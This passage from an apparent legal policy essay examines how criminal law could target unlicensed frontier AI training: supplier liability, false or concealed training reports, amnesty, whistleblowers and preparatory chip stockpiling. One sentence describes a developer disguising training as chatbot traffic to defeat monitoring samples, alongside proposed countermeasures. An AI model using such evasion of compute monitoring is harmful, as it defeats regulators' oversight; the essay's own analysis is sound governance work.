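Other defendants have fared worse. The Justice Department's *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison* reports a 63-month sentence for Yi-Chi Shih, who conspired to send chips with military uses to China, though a jury had also convicted him of several other crimes, including mail fraud. The threat of prison has not ended the trade. In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of another company in the Los Angeles area with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's release *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

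Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case told the court that exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licenses at the time, so shipments labeled for those countries looked legal when they left. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Commerce announced on November 16 that advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will need licenses unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

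### Choosing not to know

If a supplier tries to avoid guilt by not asking questions, a court can use the doctrine of willful blindness to treat the supplier as knowing a fact that it deliberately avoided confirming.

Under the leading definition of willful blindness, the accused must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Supreme Court set out this definition in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. A subsidiary of Global-Tech, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by its French competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that the subsidiary was willfully blind.

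The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts have used its definition since. A cloud salesperson is willfully blind if she thinks a customer is probably a front for a barred developer and tells a colleague to cancel a routine ownership check. If she suspects something but neither investigates nor avoids finding out, she may only be reckless. If the thought never occurs to her, she has no guilty knowledge, even if a careful person would have noticed.

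This weakens a statute that requires knowledge. A cloud company could train its sales staff to process orders quickly without thinking about the customer's purpose. Some of the staff would then neither know the purpose nor be willfully blind to it, and the company would still be paid for the computing.

### A list or a duty to detect

With a public list, the government has to find the barred projects, and suppliers only have to check customers' names against the list. A supplier who knows that a customer is listed has little basis for claiming that the law was unclear. The Commerce Department's Entity List works this way for exports. The developer should be able to challenge its listing in court, but the supplier doesn't need that right because it can refuse the business.

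A list is weak because anyone can register a new company. Sanctions law partly solves this by also blocking unlisted companies in which listed people own 50 percent or more. But a front company with a false owner on its documents would still pass, as would a secret project the government didn't know about.

A duty to detect suspicious use could catch both. Some warning signs are obvious. The Justice Department's release *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested*, about a case in Tampa, alleges that the smugglers bought their chips through a company called Janford Realtor. A seller might reasonably have asked why a real-estate company needed advanced AI hardware. Other signs, such as a new company, an unusual payment route, or a customer who won't describe its work, are weaker because plenty of honest startups have all three.

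"Suspicious" is therefore a poor element for a serious crime. British terrorism law comes close to using it. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a person who provides money can be guilty if they have "reasonable cause to suspect" that it may be used for terrorism, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. Sally Lane and John Letts sent money to their son, who had gone to Syria and was suspected of joining ISIS. In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the parents suspected anything, only that what they knew gave them reasonable cause to. A jury later convicted them over a payment of £223, and they received suspended sentences.

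A chip dealer has less sympathetic motives than a parent, but under the same standard jurors would search ordinary emails for warning signs that seem obvious only after the customer turns out to be a criminal. It would be better to make it a crime to knowingly supply a listed project, and to enforce the duty to look for unlisted ones with civil penalties.

### Four suppliers

Suppose the government puts an unlicensed developer on a public list of barred projects and forbids anyone to supply it. The developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations anyway, with help from four suppliers.

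A chip reseller sells 8,000 chips to a new company. He sees that the payment came from the listed developer and changes the payer's name on the invoice, but has no idea what the chips are for. An account manager at a cloud company rents 20,000 linked chips to another front company for "video editing". She is almost sure that the customer is the listed developer and is training a huge model. When a colleague offers to check, she tells him not to, because if she is right, they would have to cancel the contract.

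A landlord leased his data center to the developer before the listing. His lawyer tells him he must now cut off the power, but he keeps it on for the rent and assumes the tenant is only running old models. A lender finances $100 million of chips without checking the list.

| Supplier | Knowledge of the unlawful run (2339A model) | Knowledge that the customer is barred (2339B model) | Willful breach of the supply ban (export-control model) | Aiding and abetting |
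|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip reseller | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty, if the false invoice persuades the jury that he knew the sale was illegal | Not guilty |
| Cloud account manager | Guilty through willful blindness | Guilty through willful blindness | Probably guilty | Probably guilty, though her lawyer would cite *Taamneh* |
| Landlord | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Lender | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

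The 2339A model and the accomplice rule don't cover the reseller or the landlord, because neither man knew about the run. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to cut a barred developer off from hardware. The 2339B model covers both men, but it would make the landlord a criminal as soon as he heard about the listing, even if he wanted to comply. He needs a fixed period to end the lease, perhaps 30 days, or a shorter one if the regulator knows that a run is under way.

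The lender escapes criminal liability under every model because it never checked whether the borrower was barred, although checking would have taken minutes. A civil penalty tied to the size of the loan would give it a strong reason to check next time. S. 5493's ban on funding could be harsher, since it applies without a list of barred borrowers and a reckless lender could go to prison.

A legislature could use the 2339B model for listed projects and the 2339A model for unlisted ones. Section 832 of the federal criminal code already punishes knowing material support for certain foreign weapons programs. Requiring willfulness would add protection for suppliers who misunderstood the rules, but a supplier who knows that the customer is on a list of barred projects will rarely have misunderstood them.

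### The providers' objections

Cloud companies have several reasons to dislike a duty to check for illegal training, and one is privacy. Their customers store medical records and trade secrets, and many would leave if the provider read their files.

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer's computing use without reading the customer's data. It already counts chip-hours to calculate the bill, and it knows whether the customer asked for thousands of chips with fast connections between them. The law can limit the reporting duty to this information. Federal law similarly requires online providers to report the child sexual abuse images they know about, but not to search for them. An AI statute would also need to permit the reports explicitly, since the Stored Communications Act restricts what cloud companies may tell the government about their customers.

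False alarms are a stronger objection. A popular chatbot can use as many chip-hours to answer its users as a training run does, and a provider may not be able to tell the two apart from billing records. Suppose that 2 of a provider's 1,000 largest customers are fronts for barred projects, and that a check flags both of them along with 5 percent of the rest, or about 50 innocent customers. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the provider then asked the flagged customers for a license number, but not if it cut off their service.

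Companies can report too much when the penalties for failing to report are too high, as has happened in banking. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, many more than investigators could follow up. Cloud companies would similarly report nearly every large customer if a missed report could lead to prison.

The cost of checking customers' identities depends mostly on how much computing a customer must rent before the duty applies. If the threshold were 1 million chip-hours a year, it would cover only customers paying about $2 million or more, and a provider can afford to check who they are. A developer could stay below the threshold by splitting a run of 10^26 operations among about 70 providers, but coordinating training across so many sites would be difficult.

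Providers can also argue that a determined smuggler will deceive them anyway, but checks do stop some deals. Gerut describes how one company's compliance controls stopped an alleged attempt in 2023 to order 750 servers for $170 million through phony buyers in Thailand. In the Supermicro case, however, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw nonworking dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, according to EconoTimes. A provider that runs proper checks and is still deceived should not face charges.

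A safe harbor can make that protection explicit. British money-laundering law offers a model. A bank that suspects a transaction can report it to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to proceed. If the agency doesn't refuse within seven working days, the bank can go ahead without committing the main money-laundering offenses. An AI regulator could offer cloud companies the same arrangement if they had checked the customer's name, owners and license. American banks also have immunity from lawsuits by customers they report, and cloud companies would need it too, because a wrongly delayed training run could cost the customer millions. None of this should protect an employee who knows that the customer's license is forged and files a report to start the seven-day period.

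## When should hiding or misreporting a training run be a crime?

A developer that owns its data center has no cloud company counting its chip-hours, so a regulator depends heavily on what the developer reports. The developer can hide an illegal run by failing to report it, reporting a false number of operations, destroying or altering the logs, or interfering with inspectors and their equipment. Failing to report may be an oversight, but altering logs is usually deliberate.

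### Why the lie can be easier to prove than the run

To convict someone of unlicensed training, a prosecutor has to prove how many operations the run used, which may involve a long argument about which ones count. She may be able to prove that a report was false with only a form that lists the total as 9 × 10^25 operations and an internal spreadsheet that lists it as 1.2 × 10^26. If the same person signed the form and wrote the spreadsheet, the spreadsheet also proves that the signer knew the report was false.

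Martha Stewart, the businesswoman and television host, sold her shares in the drug company ImClone in December 2001, a day before bad news about its main drug came out. Prosecutors never charged her with insider trading, and the judge threw out a charge of securities fraud. But in 2004 a jury convicted her of obstructing the investigation and lying to investigators, and she spent five months in prison.

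Federal agents visited James Brogan, a union official, at home and asked whether he had taken money from a company whose workers the union represented. He said no, and they told him they had records showing that he had. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for that answer. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but warned that the law lets officials manufacture crimes by asking questions they can already answer. An AI statute could avoid this by punishing false written declarations but not unprepared answers to an inspector.

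Concealment is more serious under a treaty because each government has to judge whether the others are cheating. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must report any run above 10^22 operations before it starts, and include the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. The state must also send the coalition a register of its chip clusters and update it every 90 days. Governments would have to compile much of this from what companies tell them, so a company's lie would make its country's declaration false. Even if the hidden run were small, rival governments might suspect a state program and start their own.

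The draft forbids states from using deliberate concealment to defeat verification and requires them to penalize restricted research. But its articles on training and chips specify no penalty for a company that files a false report. The agreement depends heavily on those reports, so it should require a penalty for false ones.

### Existing crimes of concealment

The table shows the closest American crime for each act.

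| Act | Closest existing crime | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to report | Withholding a report required by chemical-weapons law | Willfulness | 1 year |
| Reporting falsely | False statements, section 1001 | Knowledge and willfulness | 5 years, or 8 in terrorism cases |
| Destroying or altering records | Section 1519 | Knowledge, with intent to obstruct | 20 years |
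| Blocking an inspection | Impeding a chemical-weapons inspection | Willfulness | 1 year |
| Tampering with monitoring equipment | Clean Air Act | Knowledge | 2 years |

*18 U.S. Code § 1001* makes it a crime to lie about a "material fact" in any matter within federal jurisdiction. A fact is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if the lie fools nobody. The Sanders and Casar summary of S. 5493 mentions no reporting offense, but section 1001 would automatically cover lies to the department the bill would create.

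Section 1001 also covers concealing a fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but it does not generally require people to volunteer information. David Safavian, a federal official, asked ethics officers about a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff and did not tell them everything about Abramoff's interest in government property. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned his concealment convictions because no law clearly required him to disclose more. A developer who hides a training run by staying quiet could use the same defense unless a statute requires a report.

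Congress passed *18 U.S.C. § 1519* in 2002, after the auditors of the energy company Enron shredded documents. It punishes anyone who destroys or falsifies a record or "tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. The investigation need not have begun. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, covers an "actual or contemplated investigation". An engineer who wipes the logs because she expects inspectors next month is guilty, while one who deletes them every 90 days to save space is not. An AI law should set a minimum period for keeping logs, so that routine deletion can't serve as an excuse. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make large developers keep their audit reports for as long as they deploy a model, plus five years.

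In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that "tangible object" in Section 1519 covers only objects that record or preserve information, and so excludes fish. The defendant was a fishing captain who had his crew throw undersized grouper overboard after an officer told him to bring them to port. Under this reading, a hard drive of logs qualifies, and so does a security camera that stores its footage. A network cable probably doesn't, although removing it might hide that two clusters worked together.

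Tampering with equipment therefore needs its own offense, as in the Clean Air Act. Such tampering can be subtle. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and one manager, Oliver Schmidt, was sentenced to seven years in prison. An AI developer could write software that makes training look like ordinary chatbot traffic whenever a monitoring program takes a sample. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors rerun declared workloads to check them, which would make such deception harder.

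Chemical-weapons law is the closest example of a treaty that relies on companies' declarations. The 1998 American statute allows up to a year in prison for deliberately withholding a required report or blocking an inspection. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 punishes an unexcused failure to provide information with a fine, and a knowingly false answer with up to two years in prison. Britain's distinction is sensible because someone who knowingly gives a false answer must have considered the question. But both countries set these penalties far below those for making a weapon, so someone who has already made one has a strong incentive to hide it. ControlAI's bill would have the same weakness, with two years for concealment and life for the main offense.

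### Civil penalties in the AI laws

California and New York don't require developers to report each training run, but they do require reports of safety incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

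The penalties for missing or false reports are civil in both states. California's $1 million maximum applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements, as Public.Law's copy of the code shows. The legislature cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have gone further by expanding the crime of perjury, according to the California Legislature's summary.

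The federal *Frontier Act* would also use civil penalties, but larger ones. A developer that knowingly published an inaccurate report on a model could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. False information in the separate disclosure statement, which identifies the company and its owners, would cost the developer $10,000 a day. Because that statement goes to a federal official, a deliberate lie in it could also be a crime under section 1001.

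### When a report is a confession

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from making people testify against themselves in a criminal case. If training a model with more than 10^26 operations is illegal and the law also requires a report of every such run, anyone who reports one truthfully is confessing to a crime.

James Marchetti took bets in Connecticut, where gambling was a crime. Federal law required him to register as a gambler and pay a $50 tax, and the tax authorities let local police see the list of those who paid. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish him for failing to register or pay, because registering or paying would have incriminated him. On the same day, it applied this reasoning to a tax on bets in *Grosso v. United States* and to possession of an unregistered sawed-off shotgun in *Haynes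 v. United States*.

Congress rewrote the gun law within a year. Under the new version, the maker or seller registers the weapon, and the government may not use the registration as evidence against that person for an earlier or simultaneous crime. It may still prosecute someone for a false registration. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Freed*, the hand-grenade case.

An AI law could copy this use restriction, but prosecutors may then have to show that their other evidence did not come from the report, because the gun law also bars indirect use of the information. That would be difficult if the regulator found the run through the report.

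A better solution is to set the reporting threshold well below the criminal one, so that most reports don't reveal a crime. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Court upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. The law applied to all drivers, and most accidents don't involve a crime. If developers had to report runs above 10^25 operations and only unlicensed runs above 10^26 were criminal, most reports would likewise describe lawful work. The draft treaty leaves a wider gap, requiring reports from 10^22 operations and banning runs from 10^24.

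Requiring reports on hardware is safer still, because owning chips is normally legal. Romney's U.S. Senate bill would have set up a reporting procedure for data centers that can perform 10^20 operations per second at their peak. That threshold would miss some large runs. A cluster of 30,000 chips could complete a 10^26-operation run in about three months, yet its peak speed would be less than a third of the threshold.

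### Companies have no privilege, but their employees do

The self-incrimination problem is much smaller for AI than it was for gambling, because companies do most of the training and a company has no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president and only shareholder of two small companies refused to give a grand jury their records because handing them over would incriminate him. The Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, because the person who keeps a company's records holds them on its behalf. However, prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced the records.

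An AI company would therefore have to hand over its logs and file its reports, even if they proved it had broken the law. An employee can still refuse to answer questions about her own part in the run. If signing the report would incriminate her, the company must find someone else to sign. The Court held in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that a company facing written questions from the government must appoint someone who can answer them without incriminating themselves.

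A researcher who trains a model in her own name rather than through a company keeps the full privilege against self-incrimination. She may refuse to give an incriminating answer, but under *Brogan* she may not give a false one. Lawmakers could limit the use restriction to people like her, so that companies' reports could still be used as evidence against the companies.

European law gives companies more protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission can demand documents and facts from a company but can't make it admit to an infringement. If the offense consists only of using more than a set number of operations in a training run, a company could argue that reporting its number is an admission, even though the number looks like a fact.

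### A sample offense and three firms

A reporting offense could read:

> (1) A developer must report any training run of more than 10^25 operations before starting it, and must report the final total within 30 days of finishing.
>
> (2) A developer that learns a report is materially wrong must correct it within 10 days.
>
> (3) A person commits an offense by knowingly making a materially false report, or by deliberately causing a developer to miss a deadline in (1) or (2) while knowing of the duty.
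>
> (4) An error is material if it hides that a legal limit was crossed or exceeds 30 percent of the true total.

Suppose three firms each run 30,000 chips for 116 days. Each run uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and each firm reports 9 × 10^25, just under a license limit of 10^26.

The first firm assumed its chips ran at 30 percent of peak speed, when they ran at 40 percent. It believed its report, so nobody there is guilty of the reporting offense. The regulator could still seek a civil penalty if the firm was careless, for example, if it had exact logs and didn't check them.

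The second firm makes the same mistake, but a week after filing, an engineer notices it and tells the compliance director, who decides not to correct the report. Section 1001 fits this case badly because the report was honest when the firm filed it. The duty to correct covers the case by making the director guilty once the 10 days run out. The engineer is not guilty, because she did what she could by telling him.

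The firm might argue that the 10 days began only when the director finished a lengthy review. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House, addresses the same question for incident reports by starting its seven-day period when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that an event has occurred. An AI statute could use the same wording to start the period for corrections, but it should require actual knowledge for a prison sentence.

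At the third firm, the director knows the true total from the beginning, reports the lower one, and has the logs altered to match. He commits the sample offense as soon as he files the report. If the regulator is a federal agency, altering the logs also exposes him to up to 20 years in prison under section 1519, which could be far more than the sentence for the unlicensed run. A legislature could write a milder AI offense for altering logs, but prosecutors could still bring charges under section 1519 unless Congress amended it.

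His lawyer might argue that 9 × 10^25 was correct under another counting method. The reporting form should therefore require the number of chips, their hours of use and their measured speed, as well as the total computation. A false chip count is much harder to explain innocently.

### Amnesty for prompt correction

The second firm's director has a reason to stay silent, because correcting the report would reveal an unlicensed run. A promise not to prosecute the reporting error alone wouldn't help him much. The amnesty has to cover the run as well, at least if the firm didn't know it was exceeding the limit.

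But an amnesty for every run would encourage cheating. The third firm could finish its model, confess the next day, and keep the weights. The law should therefore deny amnesty to anyone who knew the report was false when it was filed, and should require other firms that confess to stop training and secure the model until the regulator decides what to do with it.

The correction must also come before the regulator is about to find the error. American perjury law has a similar rule for false testimony in court. The statute appears intended to let a witness escape prosecution by admitting the lie in the same proceeding, if the lie hasn't substantially affected the proceeding and it isn't already evident that the lie will be exposed. Courts disagree about whether the witness must meet both conditions or only one, so an AI statute should state that it requires both.

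Companies that knowingly misreport a training run need a different incentive to come forward. In price-fixing cases, the Justice Department promises not to prosecute the first company that reports a cartel and cooperates, and it can extend the promise to that company's employees. This works because each cartel member fears that another will confess first. An AI company acting alone has no other members to fear, but its own employees might report it first.

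### Employees who report

An engineer who sees a false training total may be the only person who can expose it. SB 53 protects some of these engineers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the act doesn't require developers to report their training totals, so it might not protect an engineer who knows only that her employer understated one.

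The legislature also removed contractors from the protection, according to the Assembly's analysis. That would be a serious gap in a compute law, since contractors often build and maintain the clusters. Scher and colleagues would protect contractors, suppliers and family members, cancel any confidentiality agreement that would prevent reporting, and offer asylum to people who report violations from abroad.

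Making false reports about training runs a federal crime would automatically give some protection to employees who expose them. Under section 1513 of the federal criminal code, anyone who fires or otherwise retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense faces up to 10 years in prison. The section doesn't protect an employee who tells only her manager, so an AI statute should cover internal whistleblowing as well.

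Some of the best witnesses will have taken part in the deception. A junior engineer who altered a log on the director's orders has committed a crime, and protection from dismissal does little for him if he expects to go to prison. The statute could give him immunity if he did not plan the deception and reports the false log before investigators contact him. The director should not be able to get immunity by reporting the engineer.

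## Can stockpiling chips or planning a run be punished before training starts?

By the time an employee reports a hidden training run, the model may be finished. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A court could still imprison the developer, but it could not find and delete every copy. A law meant to stop a dangerous model from existing needs to give police legal grounds to step in before the run ends, and ideally before it starts. Attempt, conspiracy and possession offenses can all provide those grounds, at different points between planning and the start of training.

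### Attempt and conspiracy

In American federal law, a person attempts a crime by intending to commit it and taking a "substantial step" toward it. Many courts follow the Model Penal Code in also requiring that the step strongly confirm the person's criminal purpose. In *United States v. Harper* (1994), the defendants jammed a cash machine so that technicians would come and open it, then waited nearby in a parked car. A federal appeals court overturned their convictions for attempted bank robbery because they had not yet made a move toward the technicians or the money, but it upheld their convictions for conspiracy.

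Buying chips, like jamming the machine, makes the crime possible without beginning it. It is also weak evidence of purpose, because companies with lawful plans place identical orders. Starting an unlicensed run set to pass 10^26 operations would clearly be a substantial step.

In English law, an attempt begins later. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. Gary Geddes entered a school lavatory block with a knife, rope and masking tape, and a jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in *R v Geddes* (1996), partly because he had never approached a pupil. Under this test, a developer could probably finish building a cluster for an illegal training run without being guilty of an attempt.

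A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The general federal conspiracy law, which carries up to five years in prison, also requires one of them to do something to carry out the plan. This overt act can be lawful in itself, such as paying a deposit on chips. English law doesn't require an overt act. Conspiracy therefore applies much earlier than attempt, but it doesn't cover someone who plans alone.

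Suppose two American founders' messages prove that they intend to train a model using more than 10^26 operations without a license. The table shows when each crime would apply, and when a possible new offense of keeping an unregistered cluster would apply.

| Latest step | Federal conspiracy | Federal attempt | Attempt under English rules | Keeping an unregistered cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree on the plan | Not yet | No | No | No |
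| They hire engineers | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| They buy 30,000 chips | Yes | Arguable | No | Not until they have the chips |
| They link the chips at a hidden site | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| They start the run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There is no general federal crime of attempt, so Congress has to include attempts in each new offense. Sanders and Casar's summary of S. 5493 includes them, which could make the bill apply very early. The introduced version forbids developing a banned system, which is a long process, so a prosecutor could argue that ordering the chips is an attempt. She could also charge an investor with attempting to fund a system that nobody has begun to build, though she would have to prove intent in both cases.

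An earlier proposal, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (Sanders, 2026), would halt all such construction until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. This would remove the need to prove a builder's intent, but it would also stop lawful projects.

### Chemicals and germs

Possession offenses punish people for having something, so the prosecutor doesn't need to show that they took any step toward using it. Some of these offenses also require a forbidden purpose. Section 841(c) of the federal drug laws makes it a crime to possess certain chemicals with intent to make an illegal drug. It also covers people who possess the chemicals with reasonable cause to believe that someone will use them that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years for chemicals on the stricter of two lists, which includes pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can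 be made into methamphetamine.

Congress added a fixed limit for pseudoephedrine, which millions of people buy for colds. Nobody may knowingly buy more than 9 grams at retail in 30 days, whatever the reason, and buyers must show identification and sign a logbook. Such limits are easy to enforce, but they can also catch people who have no criminal purpose. In 2009 police in Indiana arrested Sally Harpold, who had bought one box of medicine for her husband and another for her adult daughter within a week. The two boxes together exceeded a state limit of 3 grams.

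The law on biological weapons has a more flexible test. Section 175(b) of the federal criminal code, which Congress added in 2001, punishes anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent or toxin "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose such as research does not reasonably justify. The maximum sentence is 10 years. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the person planned to use it as a weapon. Possession with that plan is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of life.

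This works well when there is no innocent explanation. Roger Bergendorff, who kept the poison ricin in a Las Vegas motel room, pleaded guilty to possessing it in 2008. It works less well for unusual but harmless people. In 2004 Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called an ambulance when his wife died in her sleep, and the police noticed the harmless bacteria he used in his art. Federal agents investigated him for a biological weapons offense. The grand jury instead indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the charges in 2008.

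A similar test for AI chips would be whether someone has more than a lawful purpose reasonably justifies. No amount of ricin in a motel room is justified, but there is no such baseline for chips. A company with 30,000 of them might be running a chatbot, renting them out, or waiting for a license to train. It might also have overestimated demand and bought too many. Jurors would have to decide whether the company's business plan was reasonable, and the company could not know in advance what they would decide.

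The test would be more useful to an inspector than to a jury. A regulator could require owners of large clusters to declare what their chips are for. It could then compare those declarations with electricity use and customer bills, and investigate if they don't match. A mismatch would be a good reason to grant a search warrant, but the law shouldn't define a felony that way.

### What a limit on chips would prevent

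A fixed limit is clearer, and its effect is easy to calculate. The length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of the cluster's chips.

An Nvidia H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the newer B200 about 2.25 × 10^15. The table assumes that the chips run continuously at 40 percent of these speeds.

| Cluster | 10^24 operations, H100s | 10^24 operations, B200s | 10^26 operations, H100s | 10^26 operations, B200s |
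|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 5 years | 2.2 years | 500 years | 220 years |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 13 days | 8 years | 3.5 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 hours | 29 days | 13 days |

A limit of 16 chips would make a run of 10^24 operations very slow and one of 10^26 practically impossible. But it is far lower than a country needs if it licenses only runs above 10^26. Finishing such a run within a year takes about 8,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 8,000 would have cost about $250 million. A limit of a few thousand H100s would not affect most universities and small companies.

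The last row shows why a law against possession can't replace monitoring. The owner of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in less than 12 hours. No investigator could get a warrant and reach the building in time unless the regulator was already monitoring the cluster.

A limit on possessing chips also does little about people who start with someone else's model. Sixteen H100s can train it further with 10^23 operations in six months, and Muennighoff and colleagues improved a small model with far less. The limit also doesn't stop a developer from renting chips, since the cloud company would possess them. The law would have to cover that developer through licenses for training and duties on suppliers.

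### The 16-chip limit in MIRI's treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a version of MIRI's treaty published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would give governments 120 days to find clusters above the limit of 16 H100s, move them to monitored facilities and register them with an international agency. Broken chips would count as working until the agency certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

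The limit is based on computing speed, so it allows fewer chips as they get faster. Seven B200s would fall just below it, but a standard server with eight would exceed it. This is better than limiting the number of chips, which would permit more computing with each new generation. However, someone could break the law with a single server, so sellers would need to tell buyers how many H100s their server equals.

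The draft is unclear about a cluster of exactly 16 H100s. Its definition covers clusters with "greater than" that capacity, while its exemption for unmonitored chips describes them as having "less than" that capacity. The question would come up often, because two ordinary eight-chip servers add up to 16. The agency could settle it with a letter under a treaty, but under a criminal law the owner should get the benefit of the doubt. It would be better to correct the wording.

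Keeping an unregistered cluster is not a crime under the draft. The duty to declare clusters falls on governments, and the article that requires them to penalize people covers only restricted research. The rule that presumes an intent to build superintelligence doesn't cover owning hardware either, because it applies only to development beyond the training limits. Yet the draft would allow governments, as a last resort, to use military force against AI hardware on credible evidence that someone "imminently intends" to break the rules in order to build superintelligence. It would be strange to allow an attack on a data center before training starts without first requiring every country to make hiding one a crime.

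### Objections to punishing preparation

Critics of preparatory crimes object that the conduct is too remote from any harm. Before a chip order can lead to a catastrophe, the developer has to build the cluster and start and finish the training run, the model has to turn out to be dangerous, and someone has to misuse it or lose control of it. Schlangen complains in Reason that S. 5493 bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection applies even more strongly to stockpiled chips.

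In *Overcriminalization* (2008), Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, sets several conditions for laws against creating risks. The risk must be substantial, the law must reduce it, and the person must be to some degree culpable for the harm that might follow. A limit on chips would probably reduce the risk, but whether the risk is substantial is disputed. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, but that figure is for future AI progress as a whole, and the risk from one company's chips is much smaller. Culpability is the hardest condition to meet. A founder who stockpiles chips may believe that her model will be harmless, and it is difficult to blame her for a disaster she neither wanted nor expected.

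In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to prevent harm. But they worry about convicting people for what they might do later, because someone who has only prepared a crime can still decide not to commit it. When the police step in earlier, there is less evidence of what the person would have done, so a jury has to infer more from ambiguous facts.

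The US Constitution limits what a law can let jurors infer from possession. A jury convicted Timothy Leary under a law that let jurors infer from his possession of marijuana that he knew it was illegally imported. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court rejected the inference because there was no good reason to think that most people with marijuana knew where it came from. A law that let jurors infer a plan for illegal training from a large number of chips would probably fail for the same reason, since most large clusters have lawful uses.

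### Registration, purpose and a way out

An offense of knowingly keeping an unregistered cluster would avoid most of these problems. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had the chips and hadn't registered them, but not what she planned to do with them. The offense also doesn't depend on a distant catastrophe, because the regulator immediately loses the ability to check how a hidden cluster is used. An honest owner can comply by filling in a form. The Supreme Court did not require knowledge of the missing registration in *Freed*, the hand-grenade case, but AI chips are ordinary business equipment, and their owner might not suspect that they must be registered. A prison sentence should therefore require proof that the owner knew of the duty, and those who simply missed the deadline should be fined.

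For people who register their chips and still plan an illegal run, a legislature could borrow the purpose requirement from section 841(c):

> (1) No person shall acquire AI chips, or link them into a cluster, for the purpose of conducting a training run without a required license.
>
> (2) The number of chips alone is not sufficient evidence of that purpose.
>
> (3) It is a defense that the person voluntarily gave up the plan before training started and before learning of an investigation, and registered or disposed of the chips.

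A company that buys chips while its license application is pending would not be guilty if it meant to wait for the answer, but it would be if its messages showed that it planned to train even if refused. The clause would also cover a person acting alone, which conspiracy law does not. It would miss a developer who keeps her intentions to herself, but the registration offense would apply if she hid the cluster.

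The defense in paragraph (3) answers part of Ashworth and Zedner's objection by giving people a reason to change their minds. Congress would have to write it into the statute, because federal courts have generally refused to excuse someone who abandons an attempt after taking a substantial step. German law does excuse a person who voluntarily gives up an attempt. The word "voluntarily" should exclude a developer who stops only because the money ran out or the chips failed, since she may try again when conditions improve. If several people planned the run, one who leaves should also have to warn the regulator, because the others could go ahead without her.

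## What do the crimes of unlicensed nuclear and pathogen work teach?

An American who builds a nuclear reactor or keeps plague bacteria without permission can go to prison even if nobody gets hurt. These crimes closely resemble an offense of unlicensed AI training, because the missing license or registration makes the conduct criminal. Sanders and Casar use nuclear law to justify the 20-year maximum in S. 5493.

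### Nuclear licenses and the sentences behind them

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts its license requirements and its penalties in different sections. Section 2131 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone in the United States to make, possess, use, import or export a "utilization or production facility" without a license. Such facilities are mainly reactors and plants that produce nuclear material. Section 2077 restricts plutonium and enriched uranium in a similar way.

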